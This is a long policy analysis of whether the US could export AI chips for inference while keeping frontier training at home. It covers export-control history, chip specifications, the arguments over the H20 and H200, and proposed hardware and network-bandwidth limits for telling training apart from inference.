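# Exporting AI Inference but Not Frontier Training: Can the Line Hold, and Would It Keep a US Lead?

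## What the proposal says and the terms needed to judge it

The United States restricts exports of the chips used to build and run artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2022, officials and analysts have argued over how strict these restrictions should be and what they should target. One proposal would let data centers abroad use American AI chips for inference, which means running models that are already trained, but not for frontier training, the computation that produces a new model at or near the best in existence. Frontier training would stay in the United States or, in some versions of the proposal, in the countries of its closest allies as well.

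Washington can consider such a rule because American companies design most of the chips. Nvidia had about 90 percent of the market for data-center AI processors (GPUs), according to Egan's 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), *Global Compute and National Security*.

The proposal has no single author or text. Egan's strategy is close to it, keeping frontier training in the United States and its closest allies and giving other partners "subfrontier" computing power. That strategy limits the amount of computing power a partner gets, so a partner under the limit could still train smaller models of its own. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration dropped that May, had a similar purpose. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the rule's designers wanted the largest computing clusters and the most powerful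 systems to remain in the United States and a few allied countries, while most commercial activity went on largely as before. An inference-only rule restricts what the chips are used for, so it depends on somebody being able to tell what they are doing.

### Three kinds of customer

The mildest version covers US companies that run data centers in partner countries. Microsoft, for instance, operates a site in the United Arab Emirates for which the US government approved chip exports in December 2024. The US company controls the chips and is subject to US law, while the host country supplies land, electricity and often much of the money. In *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries Are Any Good* (2025), Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy reason that US officials have less reason to worry about chips being diverted to an adversary when a US company is ultimately responsible.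 They also concede that US companies see little of what their customers do with the chips, and that it may be unclear which country has final authority over the data center's systems.

A second version lets companies in partner countries own the chips. The preliminary agreement that the United States and the Emirates reached in May 2025 combined both versions. According to Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals*, the Emirates could import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with 20 percent (100,000) going to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to US companies operating there. Saudi Arabia's state-backed company Humain was to receive 18,000 in the first phase of its own deal. Once a foreign company owns the chips, Washington has the promises it obtained beforehand and the threat of refusing the next shipment. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy consider that threat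 the strongest tool available because AI chips need replacing after only three to five years.

The most disputed version of the proposal concerns companies headquartered in China, which could buy chips or rent them in someone else's data center. The debate has centered on the H20, which Nvidia designed for China to fit within US limits and marketed for inference. Leicht, in *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports*, reconstructs the argument for selling it without endorsing the sale. The argument is that US policy had targeted China's ability to develop frontier models and left its wider economy alone, so selling a chip for running models is consistent with that policy. Somala, in *Ban the H20*, agrees that the controls mainly limited training hardware but regards this as their flaw.

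Renting leaves the chips outside China, where the supplier can switch them off. Leicht likes the idea but, for that reason, doubts that Beijing would accept it. Renting also lets customers train models, since they can send a training job to a distant data center as easily as a chatbot question. CNAS (2025) warned that keeping chips in US or allied data centers would not by itself stop adversaries from training frontier models on them. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy would bar Chinese customers from using foreign cloud services to train advanced models or do military or intelligence work, but would allow them other uses so that they stay dependent on foreign suppliers.

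Recent US rules treat a customer as Chinese if the company or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. A Beijing firm's Singapore subsidiary therefore counts as Chinese, even when it rents from an American company in Malaysia. One building can serve all three kinds of customer at once.

### How a model is made and used

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes how likely each possible token is to come next. The numbers inside the function are its weights, or parameters, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model.

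Pre-training sets most of these numbers. The developer starts with random weights and runs trillions of tokens of text through the model. The model predicts each next token, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the actual token and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Fine-tuning repeats the procedure on a much smaller, chosen body of text, such as legal documents or good answers to customers' questions. Reinforcement learning is also training, and its material is the model's own scored attempts. Egan notes that developers have used it to teach models to reason through problems step by step.

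Serving a model does not change its weights. The chips run a user's text through the model, which produces its answer one token at a time, with another pass through the weights for each token. More users mean more tokens, as do models that write out long reasoning before they answer. The chips need access to the weights, so a foreign data center serving an American company's best model must hold a copy of them, and they are the company's most valuable secret unless they are public.

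Training is computation that changes a model's weights, and inference is computation that runs the model to get outputs. Both terms apply regardless of the purpose or customer. A developer that runs its own unfinished model to generate attempts for reinforcement learning is doing inference, even though the aim is a better model. A hospital group that fine-tunes an existing model on its own records is doing training, although this is far from frontier training. Taken literally, "inference only" would forbid the hospital's work. But the proposal is usually meant as a ban on frontier training, which would allow it.

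### Counting the computation

Engineers measure both activities in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, and two rules of thumb give the totals:

- Training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens
- Inference FLOP ≈ 2 × parameters, for each token

The factor of 2 is there because the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token it processes. Training uses the same forward pass, then adds a backward pass that works out how to change each weight. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, which raises the factor to 6. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for any given token, and for these the formulas count only the active parameters, so a trillion-parameter model that uses 100 billion at a time counts as 100 billion. Both formulas leave out the extra computation needed for very long texts,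 and the training formula covers one successful run but not the experiments and failures before it.

Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × 10¹¹ × (2 × 10¹³), or about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Each token the model later processes for customers takes 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP. If the company serves a trillion tokens a day, it uses 2 × 10²³ FLOP daily, and after about 60 days serving has used as much computation as training did. The model's size doesn't affect this comparison, because training on one token takes as much computation as serving three. Any model trained on 20 trillion tokens therefore reaches this point after serving 60 trillion.

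The model in this example would not have been at the frontier even in 2025. Egan cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that xAI's Grok 4, released that July, took about 6.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, more than fifty times as much as the example model, on a cluster of 200,000 Nvidia GPUs. By Egan's figures, the training compute of notable models was doubling about every five and a half months, while better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of ability about every eight months. At the second rate, training a model as capable as the example would take an eighth of the compute two years later. A rule that defines frontier training by a fixed number of FLOP therefore covers a different set of models each year.

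### Chips, BIS and export licenses

FLOP measure an amount of work. Export rules measure how fast a chip can do that work by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak rate in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it operates on. Bit length is how many binary digits the chip uses for each number. A chip can usually perform twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Multiplying by bit length prevents it from scoring higher merely by using shorter numbers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) adopted TPP after companies complained that they could calculate the earlier measure in several ways.

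Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip introduced in 2022, performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800. A thousand H100s running at 40 percent of their peak rate, a reasonable figure for a large training job, would need nearly a year to perform the 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the example. TPP measures only arithmetic speed, not how much memory a chip has or how quickly it exchanges data with other chips.

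The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. An export license is its permission for a particular transaction. The exporter states what it wants to ship, to whom and for what use. BIS reviews the application with other departments and may approve it, refuse it or attach conditions. The outcome depends heavily on the presumption BIS starts from. In its 2023 rule, BIS presumed denial for advanced chips bound for China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and generally presumed approval for the other destinations that needed a license. It can also review applications case by case, with no presumption. BIS moved sales of Nvidia's H200 to China to case-by-case review in January 2026, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites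 an estimate that Chinese buyers could obtain just under a million of them. The H200 suits large-scale training as well as inference, so this change opened exports more widely than an inference-only rule would.

BIS's rules cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology, as well as later transfers from one foreign holder to another. They can also restrict how chips are used. Since November 2026, a supplier has needed a license if it knows that its chips will go into a data center that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP, about 760 H100s, to China-headquartered companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* argues that BIS already has the authority to go further and make restrictions depend on stated conditions. License requirements can also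 apply to models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) recounts how a letter required a license for any export of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models to a foreign person anywhere. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone.

### What counts as a lead

The most direct measure of a US lead is the capability gap in months, which is the time between the release of an American model and the release of a rival's model that performs as well. Egan's example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 and was released a little more than four months later. The measured gap depends on which tests are used. It also normally covers only public models, so it understates the lead of a company that keeps its best system for internal use.

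Another measure is the share of the world's AI compute, the total computing power available for AI work. Feith (2026), in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, called compute the likely decisive factor in the competition with China. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* estimates that the United States has nine to twelve times as much compute as China. Such figures need a rule for assigning data centers to countries, and the choice of rule matters under the proposal. Counting by owner would assign Microsoft's chips in the Emirates to the United States, while counting by location would assign them to the Emirates.

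The third measure is market share, meaning whose chips and models the world pays for and builds on. Nvidia's 90 percent is a market share, as is Egan's figure of 66 percent for four American companies' combined share of cloud computing worldwide. The Rhodium Group, a research firm, reports that the Trump administration defended H20 sales on market-share grounds, arguing that under a fixed limit on chip performance, Huawei would take China's large market as soon as it could make a better chip than the limit allowed.

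A single sale can move these numbers in opposite directions. Suppose the United States has nine units of compute and China has one. If American companies sell Chinese buyers one more unit, the US share of the chip market rises, but the ratio of US to Chinese compute falls from 9:1 to 4.5:1.

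## The case for selling inference and withholding training

Supporters of this approach seldom make the whole argument in one place. Officials have talked mostly about market share, Nvidia about Huawei, and independent analysts about the purpose of export controls. Their combined case rests on five premises, and different evidence would refute each one.

1. The strongest models need very large training runs, so a country short of training hardware falls behind. A frontier model made with a small run would refute this. Some observers thought DeepSeek's R1 was one, but Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* notes that the company used Nvidia chips that Chinese firms could no longer buy legally. R1 is therefore weak evidence about what a developer without such chips can do.
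2. Serving a model does not give anyone the ability to make one. This would be false if developers could turn large amounts of inference into better models, or if a data center's operators could copy the weights of the models it serves.
3. Sales of inference capacity earn revenue and tie buyers to US technology. Buyers would refute the second half by using American chips only until domestic ones were good enough.
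4. Each sale takes a customer away from Huawei or another rival. That is wrong if the rivals can already sell every chip they make.
5. Someone can tell the two uses apart. The clearest refutation would be a frontier training run on chips sold for inference that nobody noticed in time.

On the fifth premise, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) collected cases of Chinese firms training models on American chips rented abroad. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center for financial and scientific models. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models in other Southeast Asian data centers. No inference-only rule applied to these firms, so the cases show how much they want rented training capacity, but not that a supplier would fail to notice training that broke such a rule.

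### Leicht's defense of the H20

The argument is most contentious when the customer is Chinese. The Trump administration told Nvidia in April 2025 it needed a license to sell the H20 to China, then promised in July to grant the licenses. Leicht wrote the most careful defense of that reversal, without fully endorsing it.

Leicht concedes that the line between inference and training is blurry. Chinese developers can use H20s to improve and customize existing models through reinforcement learning, and many models perform better when they get more computation for each answer. This leaves a narrower claim, that a country able to buy only H20s would lack the hardware to build a competitive frontier model.

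China has other chips, however. Somala describes large stockpiles of Nvidia's A100, A800 and H800, which Chinese companies bought in 2022 and 2023. *No Red Flags*, by the supply-chain analysts Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. Each H20 that takes over serving customers can free one of these chips for training. Leicht discusses this objection as the "total compute" view, in which export controls aim to cap China's total computing power. The reply is that Beijing would see such a cap as a limit on Chinese economic growth, because both governments describe AI as a driver of the whole economy. That may be true, but it does not answer the objection that H20s can free other chips for training.

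Leicht's case rests mainly on how Beijing would react. By this account, China had adapted to losing American training chips and was building its own. Its "AI+" plans, which aim to put AI into almost every industry, need few frontier training chips but a lot of inference capacity. While that capacity stays available, both countries can treat AI as a commercial contest. The case depends on the contest going well for the United States, a premise that Leicht calls contentious but believes the Trump administration accepts. A ban on inference chips would suggest that Washington now wanted to hold back the whole Chinese economy. Beijing might then respond with sabotage, a state-run AI program, tighter controls on raw materials or an earlier move against Taiwan, though Leicht does not claim to know which.

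Some evidence suggests that Beijing retaliates. According to Rhodium, China restricted licenses for rare earths and magnets after BIS issued guidance in 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips would violate US export controls. But that guidance targeted Huawei's own products during a tariff war, so the episode doesn't show how Beijing would react to losing a chip that its officials were already discouraging companies from buying.

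### Would the sales hold Huawei back?

When a Chinese company buys Huawei's chips, Huawei gets money for its next design, and the buyer's engineers write software that makes the chips more useful to the next customer. The market-denial argument is that Huawei loses both benefits if Nvidia makes the sale. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the H20 decision in these terms, saying he wanted Chinese developers "addicted to the American AI stack", meaning the chips and the software for programming them. ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank, had already objected that banning the H20 went too far and would create openings for Chinese competitors, although it supported keeping advanced chips out of China's military systems.

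In December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was still warning that restrictions would give Huawei a protected home market in which to expand. He said the United States had already made this mistake with 5G mobile networks. His prepared remarks to two House committees are quoted in EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026).

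How much revenue Huawei loses to Nvidia depends on whether Chinese demand for AI chips exceeds supply. Suppose Chinese companies want two million AI chips in a year and domestic factories can make 400,000. If Nvidia sells them another 900,000, they are still 700,000 short and Huawei sells its entire output. Nvidia's sales would reduce the number of chips Huawei sells only once total supply passed two million, although competition might force Huawei to lower its prices before then.

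CNAS (2026) calculated that the H200 sales allowed under the January policy could be more than twice the expected 2026 output of Chinese factories. Feith's Senate testimony, published by the Hudson Institute, puts projected 2026 production at about 6.89 million chips for the American side and 62,000 to 160,000 for Huawei, both measured in Nvidia B300 equivalents. Feith adds that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly described limited access to advanced chips as a major constraint. China's shortage is so large that American chips add to Huawei's supply far more than they replace it.

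Leicht expects Chinese chip production to grow whatever Washington does, and does not rely on denying Huawei revenue. Leicht sees the benefit in software. While Chinese developers build on Nvidia's chips, they put off optimizing their models for Huawei's, which leaves Huawei's chips less useful when they become plentiful.

Rhodium agrees that Nvidia's programming system, CUDA, is much easier to use than Huawei's equivalent, but doubts the advantage will last. Huawei is reportedly developing translation software that would let programs written for CUDA run on its own chips. It did something similar with phones, keeping its operating system compatible with Android until it was ready to launch a fully independent version in 2024.

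Rhodium also finds a perverse incentive in what it calls the "sliding scale", under which Washington would permit sales of better American chips as Huawei's improved. Beijing would then have two reasons to support its chipmakers, because their progress would provide better domestic chips and push the United States to relax its limits. The Biden administration's approach, which Rhodium calls "freeze-in-place", avoided that incentive by keeping the limit low.

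So far the H200 has produced little revenue and little dependence. EconoTimes reports that customers based in China accounted for less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-center revenue in the quarter that ended in July 2026. Nvidia had licenses to sell more, but Chinese restrictions prevented it. Beijing was willing to leave its companies short of computing power to avoid the dependence Lutnick had described.

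Leicht argues that selling chips to China could also undermine the Trump administration's own goal of getting the rest of the world to build on American chips. Huawei can export few chips while Chinese companies are short of them, but every Nvidia H20 that meets demand in China could free a comparable Huawei chip for a customer elsewhere. The sales might therefore protect Nvidia's position in China while helping Huawei compete everywhere else.

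### The case for withholding inference too

Somala disputes the premise that inference does not help make models. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, can generate high-quality text for training better models, which can then generate better text. AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, also need continuous inference. The most far-reaching claim is that if AI systems design experiments and improve training methods, a country that can run more of them at once will explore more ideas, and a small early advantage may compound.

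Somala adds that export controls take one to two years to have their full effect, because buyers keep using the chips they already own. The delay is longer for inference, since an old chip remains useful for running models well after it stops being competitive for training. Somala therefore argues that waiting to impose controls until inference is plainly decisive would leave China with a large stock of chips that no later rule could remove.

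Some of Somala's evidence, however, weakens the case for a chip ban. If Somala is right that old Nvidia chips, Huawei's products and efficient software can all keep Chinese inference growing, then banning one chip achieves less. Somala also calculates that a country with one-fifteenth of its rival's hardware could run twice as much inference if its models were thirty times as efficient. That holds only if American developers don't adopt the same methods, and Somala says only that Chinese labs might withhold such methods in the future, not that they do so now.

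Hausenloy (2025), in *Exporting H20 Chips to China Undermines America's AI Edge*, raises a different objection, which would stand even if all five premises were true. Hausenloy worries less about H20s helping China build better models than about H20s letting it use existing ones on a much larger scale, serving more people and running more agents at once. On this view, a country's stock of chips sets the size of its digital workforce. Hausenloy quotes Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who considers the United States and China roughly equal in algorithms and data, and China well ahead in adding electricity supply. That leaves chips as one of the few American advantages.

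Leicht and Hausenloy agree that inference chips would help China spread AI through its economy. Leicht thinks that current deployment is worth fairly little and that threatening it is dangerous, while Hausenloy considers it a large part of what the US and China are competing for. Better measurements of what H20s can train would not settle that disagreement.

Hausenloy also rejects Nvidia's claim that restrictions speed up Chinese chipmaking, arguing that Beijing has invested billions in the industry over two decades and will keep investing regardless. If so, selling chips to China would not slow Huawei's progress much.

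In *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire's main concern about the January 2026 rule on H200 sales is enforcement. McGuire calls the rule incoherent because it acknowledges serious security risks but still creates a way to approve the sales. It would block most or all sales if applied strictly and address none of the risks if applied loosely. For instance, exporters must certify that their Chinese customers have robust procedures to keep the military from using the chips. The likeliest buyers include Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek, which McGuire says all have documented relationships with China's military and security services. Yet the Commerce Department would have few ways to prove a certification false. A Chinese buyer's promise to use chips only for inference would raise the same problem. McGuire concludes that the United States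 should sell China no AI chips.

### Who moved in 2026

US officials changed course most. In March 2025, according to Phenomenal World (2025), no major technology company dared to propose giving China access to leading American AI hardware. By January 2026 the administration had approved the H20 and opened a path for the far more capable H200. It moved back towards restriction in November 2026 with the rule limiting China-headquartered companies' access to chips in data centers abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) justifies the limit by the danger of "training or running" advanced models, so for these customers the agency now treats large-scale inference as a threat too. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what a shopping site shows. But the January path for H200 sales remained open, so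 Washington was licensing chips for use inside China while restricting Chinese companies' use of them elsewhere.

Huang kept the policy argument but gave up a factual claim that had supported it. CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026) reports that Huang was previously certain that nobody was smuggling or diverting Nvidia's chips to China. On December 3, he told senators that he believed smugglers were taking computers containing the chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Senator Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, said in the opening statement that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's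 senior Democrat, accused Huang of raising profits at the expense of national security.

In *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, McGuire (2026) still holds this view, welcomes the November rule, and expects Congress to pass a ban of at least 18 months on selling Blackwell chips to China. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also opposed selling powerful chips to China in a policy statement that July.

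Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes a split over recursive self-improvement (using AI to build the next generation of AI), which has become central to the dispute. Anthropic and many advocates of tight controls believe that the United States has a limited time to use its advantage in computing power before this process takes off. Huang and others see it as another step in AI's normal development. As models do more of the work of building their successors, it makes less sense to treat running them as harmless, which was Somala's point about automated research.

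One of Rhodium's scenarios comes close to an inference-only arrangement for China. Trump takes a transactional approach and channels Chinese companies' remote use of American chips through large US cloud providers. The providers would keep the hardware under US jurisdiction, but they would have to tell a customer's training from its inference. Rhodium thinks a muddled path between this scenario and strict enforcement is more likely.

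### Accepting the line for partners but not for China

Many people who reject inference sales to China would still sell American computing power to partner countries. Egan's strategy of "subfrontier" capacity is one version of this, and the administration's policy is another. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) commits the Bureau of Industry and Security to spreading American technology worldwide for legitimate commercial purposes while closing off Chinese remote access. The November rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States if they meet reporting requirements. The exemption depends on who controls the chips, so an American company may use them to train models as well as run them.

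Leicht and Huang are among those who defend sales to China itself, but of the two, only Leicht relies on the distinction between inference and training. Huang's argument would support selling any chip that keeps a customer from choosing Huawei, and Nvidia has sold China the H200, which is suited to both inference and training.

The market-denial argument is much stronger for sales to partner countries. A Gulf data center that buys Nvidia's chips is one fewer customer for Huawei abroad, and the sale does not relieve the shortage inside China that limits Huawei's exports. But partners have reason to worry about depending on Washington. McGuire told ChinaTalk that the letter restricting Anthropic's models covered even foreign nationals inside the United States. Washington could use a similar letter to cut off the American models running in a partner's data center, even if the partner owns the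 chips.

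## Separating the two uses by chip design and network speed

An inference-only rule would be easiest to enforce if the exported hardware could run models but not train them. US regulators have limited what a single chip may do, and researchers have proposed limiting how fast groups of chips can exchange data. Both approaches rely on differences between training and inference, but the two differ far more in network traffic than in what happens inside one chip.

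### What the hardware does in each case

Developers train a large model on thousands of chips at once. They usually split the chips into groups, each of which holds a complete copy of the model and works on different text. In every training step, each group's backward pass produces gradients, one number per weight showing how that weight should change. The groups average their gradients so that every copy changes in the same way, and only then start the next step. In *A Link Budget for Learning*, Reddy (2026) says developers normally train a large model inside one data center because of this constant exchange.

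For a model with a trillion parameters, the gradients take up about 2 terabytes at 16 bits each. A single 10-gigabit-per-second connection needs almost 27 minutes to move them. In a modern data center, a group of 128 chips, each with a 400-gigabit-per-second connection, can send the same data in about a third of a second. If each training step takes ten seconds of computation, the fast network adds little time, while the slow one makes training about 160 times slower.

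Inference needs no such exchange, because copies of a model that serve different customers can work independently. For each request, the chips first process the whole prompt at once, which keeps their arithmetic units busy. They then generate the answer, reading the weights from memory again for each token. When they generate a single stream of text, they spend most of their time reading weights, so their speed depends on memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between a chip and its memory.

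Suppose a model's weights take up 70 gigabytes (GB) and fit on one chip. The H20 has a memory bandwidth of 4.0 terabytes (TB) a second, so it can read the weights at most 57 times a second and produce at most 57 tokens a second for one stream. The H100 does arithmetic more than six times as fast, but its lower memory bandwidth limits it to 48 tokens a second. The table gives the same limit for four Nvidia chips that have mattered in US export policy.

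| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Links to other chips (GB/s) | Maximum tokens per second, one stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 990 | 15,800 | 3.35 | 900 | 48 |
| H800 | 990 | 15,800 | 3.35 | 400 | 48 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 4.0 | 900 | 57 |
| H200 | 990 | 15,800 | 4.8 | 900 | 69 |

The H20's advantage shrinks when a chip serves many people at once, because it can then read the weights once to produce a token for each of them. At 16 bits per weight, the 70 GB model has 35 billion parameters and needs 70 billion operations per token. On these figures, the H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 37 simultaneous conversations, or about 2,100 tokens a second in total. The H100 could in theory handle about 300 conversations and 14,000 tokens a second. In practice it would run out of memory first, since each conversation needs its own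 memory. The standard H100 has 80 GB, which leaves 10 GB after the model is loaded, while the H20 has 96 GB, which leaves 26 GB.

In April 2025, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, cited an estimate that the H20 was about 20 percent faster than the H100 at inference. That is plausible for tasks limited by memory, such as generating long answers. It would not hold for processing long prompts, where the H100's faster arithmetic matters.

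### Chip limits from the H800 to the H200

In October 2022, BIS began to require a license for chips going to China if they exceeded both a limit on arithmetic speed and a limit of 600 GB a second on data exchange with other chips. Nvidia had to get below only one limit to avoid the requirement, and it chose to slow the data exchange. Its H800, announced in March 2023, matched the H100 in arithmetic speed but had links to other chips that were less than half as fast.

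A slower interconnect should hurt training more than inference, but 400 GB a second was still fast enough for both. The Institute for Progress cites DeepSeek's account that the company trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in less than two months. In *Whack-a-Chip*, Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) conclude that officials set the interconnect limit without properly considering which models developers could train on chips below it.

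BIS dropped the interconnect limit in October 2023 and adopted a main TPP limit of 4,800. It set lower limits for chips with high performance relative to their area, since buyers could otherwise have combined many small chips. BIS also extended license requirements to dozens of countries that it suspected of diverting chips (CNAS, 2024). Washington stopped H800 exports that same month, after Chinese companies had been able to buy the chip for nearly seven months.

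Nvidia then designed the H20, whose TPP of 2,368 was just under one of the lower limits, 2,400. The new rule didn't restrict interconnect speed or memory, so the H20 kept the H100's full interconnect speed and got faster memory. The H20 is the closest that US chip limits have come to producing an inference-only chip, but it was still a general-purpose processor that could do everything training requires, at about 15 percent of the H100's speed.

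A buyer can make up for slow chips with more of them, so slow chips make training more expensive and harder to engineer, but not impossible. It takes between six and seven H20s to match the arithmetic speed of one H100. At the Institute for Progress's average price of $12,000 each, they cost about $80,000. The institute estimated that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had together ordered about 1.3 million H20s by April 2025. If that many could be linked and kept at 40 percent of their peak speed, they would perform the estimated 6.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP of Grok 4's training in a little over three months. Nobody has shown that a cluster of that size would work, and it would use far more electricity than one built from better chips.

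The best-known case of training on H20s is Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, a language model released in November 2024. Tencent stated in the project's documentation that it had used H20s, as Gupta and colleagues reported. They also examined Tencent's published training scripts, whose settings pointed to Nvidia data-center chips of the A100's generation or later, with fast network links, but did not identify the exact model. The Institute for Progress adds that the instructions mentioning H20s cover only fine-tuning. The public evidence therefore supports the claim that Tencent fine-tuned the model on H20s, but does not show which chips it used for the much larger pre-training run.

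H20s could have done the pre-training too. The institute calculated that 2,700 of them would have needed four to nine months for the model's reported 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, depending on how efficiently they ran. That is less than a third of the compute for the 100-billion-parameter example model, and less than a hundredth of Grok 4's. Hunyuan-Large is therefore evidence that H20s can train useful models, but not that they can train frontier ones. Gupta and colleagues also overstate the H20's abilities when they put its performance at three-quarters of the H100's, because its arithmetic speed, which matters most for training, is much lower than that.

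In April 2025, Washington began requiring licenses to sell the H20 to China because buyers there might put the chips in supercomputers, a restriction based on use rather than chip design. Nvidia disclosed that the requirement also covered any other chip with the H20's memory bandwidth or interconnect speed. The Institute for Progress had just proposed adding memory bandwidth to the permanent limits, which would have restricted chips built for inference. Washington relented on the H20 three months later, and in December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China.

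The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put that decision into effect in January. BIS reviews an application case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB a second. Both limits are just above the specifications of AMD's MI325X, which the rule names as an example alongside the H200. The H200 is well below both limits, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800 GB a second.

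The exporter must also meet conditions on supply and customers:

- The combined TPP of the chips it sends to China and Macau may not exceed 50 percent of what it has shipped to US customers of the same product.
- The sales may not delay orders from US customers or take factory capacity away from them.
- The buyer's screening against military use must also cover people who reach the chips remotely, and the exporter must list any intended remote users from China and six other countries.
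- An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from every shipment to confirm the chips' specifications.

None of these conditions separates inference from training. The laboratory measures the chips' speed, which does not show what a buyer will run on them. Exporters must report interconnect speed, the one specification that BIS limited in 2022 because it matters to large clusters, but there is no longer a maximum. BIS also plainly anticipated training. A buyer that rents out the chips must promise not to transfer "model weights trained on the AI commodities" to undisclosed users without permission.

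The H200 can do that training at frontier scale. It has the same arithmetic speed and interconnect as the H100, with faster and larger memory. A cluster of 100,000 H200s running at 40 percent of peak would take about six months to match Grok 4's estimated training compute. The Institute for Security and Technology cites an estimate that Chinese buyers could obtain roughly ten times that many H200s.

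A manufacturer could instead design a chip that is good at inference and very bad at training. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think this might take one to four years, but they warn that buyers would try hard to overcome the limits. Amazon's Inferentia, a chip sold for inference, has already proved usable for training. Scher and Thiergart think it may be impossible to let a chip run the forward pass but block the backward one, because both consist largely of the same matrix multiplications.

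### Fixed sets and capped networks

A fast inference chip can usually also train models, so some researchers have focused on the connections between chips instead. In January 2024, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the research institute RAND proposed the "fixed set", a group of chips, often called a pod, sold with fast links inside and only a slow connection to anything outside. The pod could serve a model to customers, but its owner could not efficiently join many pods for a large training run. The researchers were looking for technical features that would let the United States exempt chips from its export controls, according to Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*. rebuilding.tech later included fixed sets and deliberately restricted bandwidth among possible conditions for exporting chips.

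*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how such a set might work. Each chip would communicate only with the chips authorized for its pod, and a secure component would disable the chip if someone changed its firmware or attached extra hardware. In a more flexible version, every chip would have a cryptographic identity and a limit on how many others it could connect to, which a regulator could raise or lower. Large clusters regularly need replacement chips, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed set. Tampering is a more serious problem, because an owner who compromised only a few devices might use them to connect pods that were meant to be separate.

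Scher and Thiergart, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), propose putting the limit in the network equipment. This would work with chips already in use, but inspectors would need to visit the data center and monitor the cables with cameras. They prefer network speed to other outward signs of training, such as power use. When Meta trained Llama 3.1, its data center's power consumption swung by tens of megawatts as thousands of chips stopped and started together. But an operator could disguise such patterns by slowing training, perhaps by 20 percent, which a government or large company might find acceptable.

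Scher and Thiergart's example uses Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, and pods of 128 H100s. During training, each pod would have to send and receive about 812 GB of gradients every 6.2 seconds, or 131 GB a second in each direction. The same pod serving users would take in about 85 kilobytes (KB) of text a second, so training needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth between pods. They then suppose that developers exchange gradients a hundred times less often and compress them a hundredfold. Training would still need 13.1 megabytes (MB) a second, about 150 times as much as inference. They suggest a limit of 125 KB a second, or 1 megabit a second, which would slow even this more efficient training about a hundredfold.

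A pod has to load a model's weights before it can serve the model, and this is the one part of inference that moves a lot of data. At the limit of 125 KB a second, loading Llama 405B would take about 75 days. The data center would need a switch that occasionally allowed full speed, perhaps once every 48 hours. Inspectors would have to supervise those periods, since the same fast connection could carry training data.

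### The MIRI prototype

In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) built a small version of this system under Scher's supervision. They used two servers with two A100 chips each, joined by a 100-gigabit connection. Software on each server recorded how much data crossed the connection and raised an alert when traffic stayed above a threshold. They ran training for two kinds of language model, then inference for text, images and video.

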